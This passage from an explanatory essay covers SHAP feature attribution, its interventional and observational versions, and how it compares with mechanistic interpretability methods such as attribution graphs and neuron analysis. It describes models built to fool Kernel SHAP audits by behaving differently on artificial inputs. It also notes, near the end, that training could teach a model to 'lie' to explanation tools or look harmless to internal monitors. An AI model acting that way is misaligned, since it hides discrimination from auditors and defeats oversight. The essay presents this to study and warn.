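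Sundararajan and Najmi found a second problem, with estimating the observational formula from data. Suppose none of a patient's exact measurements occurs anywhere else in the data. Any one measurement then identifies the patient, so the first feature revealed accounts for the whole difference from the average and the rest add nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same credit, regardless of how the model uses it. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. An analyst can average over similar patients instead, but the SHAP values then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

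More refined estimates need a model of how the features depend on one another. Aas, Jullum and Løland developed several such models in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). Olsen, Glad and colleagues compared six classes of method in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). Methods that assumed a particular distribution for the data were usually the most accurate, provided the assumption was nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend either a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for the missing features, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. The task grows quickly with any method, because 20 features form more than a million sets, each with its own expectation to estimate.

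### Impossible inputs

Interventional SHAP avoids this work but runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a large loan with a tiny repayment. Chen and colleagues credit this objection to a 2019 paper by Frye and two co-authors. Frye and colleagues later argued in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that such combinations can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes. (The data manifold is the region where real examples lie.)

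Correlated features can make interventional SHAP values misleadingly large. In an extreme case, suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real example, with an average of 0, and the model is 101x₁ − 100x₂. For any real input, the output is simply x₁. At (1, 1) the output is 1, but the interventional SHAP values are +101 and −100. These values correctly describe how the formula would respond if the two inputs differed, which never happens in the data. Observational SHAP gives each feature 1/2, and would do so for any model that returns the same outputs on real data.

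Someone can also exploit the problem. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an attack by Slack and co-authors on Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP that fills in features independently. The attackers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial feature combinations that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

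Lundberg answers in the same GitHub discussion that unrealistic inputs can't be avoided. If two features are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one, no test on realistic inputs can show which one. He is right, and this also limits any compromise between the two versions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes setting features as the interventional version does but running the model only at points on the data manifold. This excludes the worst combinations, but it can't show which of two identical columns the model uses.

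Whether that matters depends on how long the correlation will last. A bank that expects loan sizes and repayments to keep moving together may not care which one its model uses, but it will care if new repayment terms are about to break that link. Lundberg's answer does not protect against a developer who has rigged the model, so an auditor worried about that should not rely on interventional SHAP alone.

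### Whether the choice undermines the method

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a "catch-22". The interventional version depends on how the model behaves on inputs it has learned little about. The observational version requires additional modelling, and its results also depend on which columns the analyst counts as features.

A small example shows this last problem. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips and the model returns 1 only if both are 1. When both are 1, SHAP gives each feature 3/8. If we add a column C that is an exact copy of B, observational SHAP gives A 5/12 and gives B and C 1/6 each. A's credit rises and the combined credit of B and C falls from 3/8 to 1/3, although the model returns the same output for every real example. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason alone.

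Chen and colleagues deny that having two versions is a critical flaw, since each is meaningful in its proper context. This answers the general charge, because two formulas with different purposes don't contradict each other. But it doesn't address the copied column, which changes the result even when an analyst has good reason to use the observational version. Their mortality experiment showed the same effect when they added body mass index to the explanation. Interventional SHAP avoids this problem when the model ignores the copy, because it gives the copy zero and leaves the other values unchanged.

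Kumar also objects to how both versions handle models that multiply features. If the features are independent and average 0, each gets an equal share of the product, even when one is 10 and the other 0.1. This is less damaging than it looks, because setting either feature to its average would reduce the product to 0, which makes an equal split reasonable.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are "ill-suited as a general solution" to measuring feature importance, and they call for methods designed around specific uses. Lundberg and his co-authors accept much of this when they say that the right version depends on the application.

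### What the software computes

Users of the SHAP software often make this choice without noticing. TreeExplainer, the part of SHAP that handles tree models, has used "auto" as its default setting since version 0.47, according to its documentation. With that default, the software computes interventional values if the user supplies background data. The documentation justifies these values by the rules of causal inference, citing Janzing and colleagues, and recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples. Dividing a model's loss among its features, as in the hospital example, works only with interventional values.

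Without background data, the software uses a third method, "tree_path_dependent". When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went down each. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that this amounts to assuming the distribution "generated by the tree".

That distribution can differ from the real one. Suppose two yes/no features are both 1 in 40% of the training data and both 0 in another 40%. Only the first is 1 in 10%, and only the second is 1 in the remaining 10%. A tree computes their AND by splitting on the first feature and then, if it is 1, on the second. For a case where both are 1, the interventional and observational versions both give each feature 0.3. The tree-path method gives the first feature 0.45 and the second 0.15, although the two are interchangeable in both the data and the function. The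 user who opened the GitHub discussion reported the same kind of asymmetry.

The subscription tutorial by Dillon and colleagues creates its explainer without background data, so running it with the current defaults produces tree-path-dependent SHAP values. Lundberg's comparison with a randomised trial doesn't cover these values.

### Grouping redundant features

Lundberg's software can also show users which features overlap. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines two features as redundant if a model could use either and be equally accurate. To measure this, the software trains small boosted-tree models to predict the outcome from pairs of features and compares their losses. It then arranges the features in a tree of clusters, where a distance of 0 means fully redundant and 1 means independent. By default, the plot brackets together features less than 0.5 apart. In the census income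 data, only marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) are that close.

According to SHAP's documentation, this is much more accurate than a table of correlations, because it measures how much the features' information about the outcome overlaps. But testing every pair of 50 features takes 1,225 small models, and testing pairs can understate redundancy spread over several columns. The brackets also don't change the SHAP values. A separate option uses the clusters when calculating the values, to avoid changing features in unrealistic ways.

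A 2026 test suggests that even modest correlations between features make importance rankings less accurate. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino simulated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features in which the outcome was a weighted sum of features plus noise. They trained four types of model, ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, and compared the top ten with the true weights over 500 runs. When the features were independent, the rankings matched the true weights almost perfectly. When the median absolute correlation was only about 0.2, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and some runs had negative agreement.

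Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods become unreliable under realistic conditions, but their test can't establish that because it compares the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with the trained models. If a model relies on the wrong one of two correlated features, its explanation should show that, but such an explanation would fail this test. Sheh, in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators, describes it as a good explanation for a potentially bad model. For the linear regressions, interventional SHAP reproduces the fitted weights exactly, apart from scaling by each feature's spread, so any large errors there would come from the fit or the scaling. The test is still a useful warning against reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives the outcome.

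Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting correlated features into meaningful groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and explaining the groups. This can remove the disagreement between the two versions. In the linear example above, x₂ and x₃ together get 5 under either formula, whatever their correlation. More generally, if the groups are independent and SHAP treats each as a single feature, both versions give every group the same credit. Chen and colleagues propose rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, in the hope of a similar result. But a group's total doesn't show which of its columns the model uses, and when many columns are correlated, choosing the groups can become a research project.

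## Input attribution compared with mechanistic interpretability

An analyst can sort the columns of a loan application into groups because each column has a meaning, which a single pixel lacks. SHAP can score every pixel in a photograph and display the scores as a heat map, but the map shows only where a network's evidence lies, not what the network detected there. Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that pixels and slices of a sound wave are poor terms for an explanation, and that this limits what people can learn from a heat map. Pictures, text and sound are also the kinds of data on which neural networks do best. He said that creating good terms for explaining such data is almost as hard as summarising with those terms, which is what SHAP does.

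### Lundberg on deep networks

In the same interview, Lundberg described feature attribution as "a summary of many counterfactuals". Each counterfactual is a run of the model with some inputs changed. A 256-by-256-pixel image has 2^65,536 on/off combinations, so SHAP needs shortcuts. Its image explainer cuts the picture in half, masks each half in turn, and subdivides the half that mattered more.

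Other SHAP explainers pass credit through the network layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. Lundberg got bad results with them on ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, when he traced the output all the way back to the pixels. Each layer requires an approximation, and the errors build up. The results became reasonable when he stopped at least ten layers short of the pixels.

Looking partway inside a model therefore helped, but Lundberg increasingly preferred to change the input and watch the output. In a large model, he said, it is easy to look inside and "find pieces that you think behave". Changing the input tests the whole system and requires fewer assumptions. He took the same view of attention maps, which show the words a language model draws on.

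The comparison in this section is not Lundberg's. He gave the interview in about 2021, before most current research on how language models work internally, and he was not addressing that research.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and the causal steps between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for such an explanation. It must be about the network itself, not a larger product that adds features such as web search. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, so a useful rule of thumb doesn't qualify. It must follow the causal steps from input to output without unexplained gaps. And it must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong.

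SHAP values describe the network itself, and anyone who can run the model can check them. They are causal in a sense, since SHAP varies the model's inputs and measures how the output changes. But they don't show any of the steps between input and output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires it to follow the same intermediate steps. Lundberg's explanation error concerns only the outputs. If a language model always adds two numbers correctly, SHAP can divide the total between them with no explanation error, regardless of how the model computes the sum.

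*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Some internal components responded to the last digits, 6 and 9, and favoured answers ending in 5. Others estimated the answer's rough size. SHAP values for the two numbers would not show either of these processes.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. They wanted to know whether the model had memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

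Attribution to the words of the prompt can't show whether the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step or had memorised the answer. Suppose the model gives Austin a probability of 0.8, which drops to 0 when someone masks either "capital" or "Dallas", and no other word matters. SHAP then gives each of the two words 0.4. Interaction values would also show that the words work only as a pair. But "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so it can't receive credit, and a model that had memorised the answer could have the same SHAP values.

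The researchers instead built an attribution graph, a map of the steps inside the model, in four stages:

1. They trained a substitute for the network's MLP layers, which process information at each position in the text. It has 30 million internal features, of which about 235 are active at a time on average. (These are not inputs. An internal feature often stands for a recognisable concept, such as Texas.)
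2. For the prompt in question, they added error terms to cover the gap between the substitute and the real network. They also copied the network's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and held them fixed.
3. They calculated how much each active internal feature contributed directly to each later one, and removed the minor contributions.
4. They labelled the remaining internal features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand.

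In the resulting graph, internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour Austin. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on the real network. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento.

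The swap partly answers Lundberg's objection to looking inside the model. The "Texas" label correctly predicted how the answer would change, which suggests it wasn't just wishful thinking. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output their most important check, for much the same reason that Lundberg preferred to perturb inputs.

### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones. They say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

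Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the substitutes match the real networks. On a small 18-layer model, their best substitute chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original for 50% of test prompts, after removing the easy ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was about 22%. They also used the graph to predict how strongly switching off one internal feature would affect another. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects, where 1 is perfect. They were fairly good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later, so errors accumulate here too, as they did in Lundberg's experience with ResNet-50.

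Holding attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in what the graph can explain. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to internal features that mark the text after "(B)", but it couldn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Masking "1945" and running the model again would at least test whether the answer depended on the date. Lundberg saw this as the advantage of perturbing inputs, since the test includes every part of the network, even the parts nobody has learned to trace.

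### Which cautions carry over

| | SHAP | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | An input, such as a word or pixel | An internal feature and its links to others |
| What researchers change | The model's inputs | Activity inside the model |
| Baseline | Background data or masked inputs | Each internal feature switched off |
| Scope | One prediction | One prompt |
| Main approximation | A sum replaces a model with interactions | A substitute replaces part of the network |
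| Can different mechanisms fit? | Yes, if their outputs match | Yes, but internal tests can rule some out |

Lundberg's advice to know what an explanation compares with applies to both input attribution and mechanistic interpretability. With SHAP, the analyst chooses the baseline explicitly, such as by blacking out part of an image, blurring it or filling it in. The baseline in an attribution graph is less obvious, because the method multiplies an internal feature's activity by the strength of its connection, which amounts to a comparison with that feature being inactive.

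Experiments inside the network can create unrealistic conditions, much as interventional SHAP creates unrealistic inputs. To suppress an internal feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value, although these features are never negative in normal operation. Replacing Texas's activity with California's from a real prompt is more natural, but when they tried replacements that were not US states, they sometimes had to apply them much more strongly.

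The strength of an intervention can even change its meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a network's activity to change its behaviour. The vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards a third, unrelated one. An additive explanation hides this kind of interaction, which here occurs inside the network. The result shows that testing a vector at one strength is not enough to establish what it means. Because Hewitt deliberately trained the vectors to behave this way, how often this happens with patterns that researchers find in a network remains unclear from this result.

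The warning about explanation error also applies, almost unchanged, to attribution graphs. SHAP values add up to the prediction however large the explanation error is. Similarly, an attribution graph's error terms make its output match the model's exactly, even if the substitute model reaches that output by different steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known structure. Cross-layer transcoders, the type of substitute that Anthropic used, can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that gives the same output. The training penalty that keeps most of their internal features inactive can encourage this rewrite. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models. The Dallas result is fairly safe from this objection because the graph showed the intermediate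 step and the swap confirmed it. But when a graph shows only a direct path, the real network may still compute the answer in several steps.

Generalizing from one case to the whole model is also difficult with both methods. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no internal feature active for all twelve. SHAP users can plot one named column across a whole dataset, whereas a researcher tracing circuits may first have to work out which internal features belong together.

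Neither method can establish what causes what in the world from a model's behaviour. Even a complete circuit diagram of the hospital model would show the drug raising predicted risk, whether or not the drug harms patients.

### Neurons as a vocabulary

Anthropic's researchers trained a substitute because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are readable after all. If so, researchers can find terms for their explanations in the network itself and avoid the substitute's errors. One well-known neuron in an early image network responds to both cats and cars, which researchers had taken as a sign that concepts were hopelessly tangled. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. A pixel heat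 map could highlight that part of the picture, but researchers get the term "V shape" from studying the neuron.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures are preliminary and depend on how much weak activity is counted and what is regarded as a single function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably.

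*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of this using a different method. It looks at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron contributes the name John, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

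They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Switching neurons off one at a time could therefore make each look unimportant, like either input in the OR example.

Understanding individual neurons isn't enough to understand a network. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From Google's smallest Gemma 3 model to its largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of leading models' inner workings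 below 0.01%. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what most neurons respond to still leaves much unknown about how they work together.

Lundberg praised concept vectors, which are patterns of a model's internal activity that stand for human concepts such as stripes. He saw them as a way to get usable terms from data like pixels, and he thought they could be combined with SHAP. Better neuron labels would also provide such terms.

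### Attribution for language models

Input attribution has also developed. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPEX, a method that searches for groups of inputs with a joint effect. Testing every possible group is impossible, so SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and that most of these are small. It masks carefully chosen combinations of inputs and works out which groups explain the changes in the model's output. This works for prompts with thousands of inputs. A later version, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many model runs.

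The researchers tested SPEX on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, which they had rewritten to have a clear answer. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, got it right only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake mainly to individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a strong joint effect of two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost stopped making the mistake.

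The result suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar wording of the dilemma. It is a good example of what a list of single-word scores can fail to show. The test is a little unfair to SHAP, though, because masking a word removes its meaning while a synonym keeps it. A word can therefore matter a great deal when it is masked but very little when it is replaced with a synonym.

Butler and colleagues apply the same technique to attention heads, the components that move information between words. In one model, heads in the early layers contributed largely independently to performance on a history test, while interactions between heads mattered more in later layers. Perturbation can therefore be used to study a network's components as well as its inputs. A mechanistic explanation would have to show both which heads work together and what they pass to one another.

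In Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the statistician Christoph Molnar argues that Shapley values remain useful for language models and that mechanistic interpretability "hasn't delivered", especially for users. A language model is a classifier that chooses the next token, so SHAP can explain that choice like any other prediction. An eight-token question with a six-token answer needs 48 values, one for each pair of input and output tokens, and explaining even one output token takes at least a couple of hundred runs of the model. Users can reduce the number of values by grouping tokens into names, sentences or paragraphs.

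Molnar is right that someone who can only send text to a commercial model can't trace its circuits, but can change the prompt and compare the answers. Companies can look inside their own models, and Anthropic now does so for practical purposes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully decomposing networks and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. The team investigates misbehaviour and looks for problems that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. This change lends some support to Molnar's doubts about the original programme, but scores for the words of a prompt would often not be enough for these new uses.

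### Training a model on its explanations

Once people can measure an explanation, they may want to train a model to produce a better one. Lundberg and colleagues tried this by penalising undesirable attributions during training. The penalty helped with shallow networks but worked less well with very deep ones. Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that he would be very cautious about the approach.

Developers add such a penalty because the explanation they want conflicts with what the model would otherwise learn. A lender might train a model to be accurate while having SHAP attribute nothing to a sensitive characteristic. If that characteristic improves accuracy, the model can score best by using it for real applicants and ignoring it on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates. People have built such deceptive models on purpose, but Lundberg worried that training could produce one unintentionally.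 He described this as "incentivizing your model to lie". The same incentive would arise if developers trained a network to look harmless to a tool that reads its internal activity.
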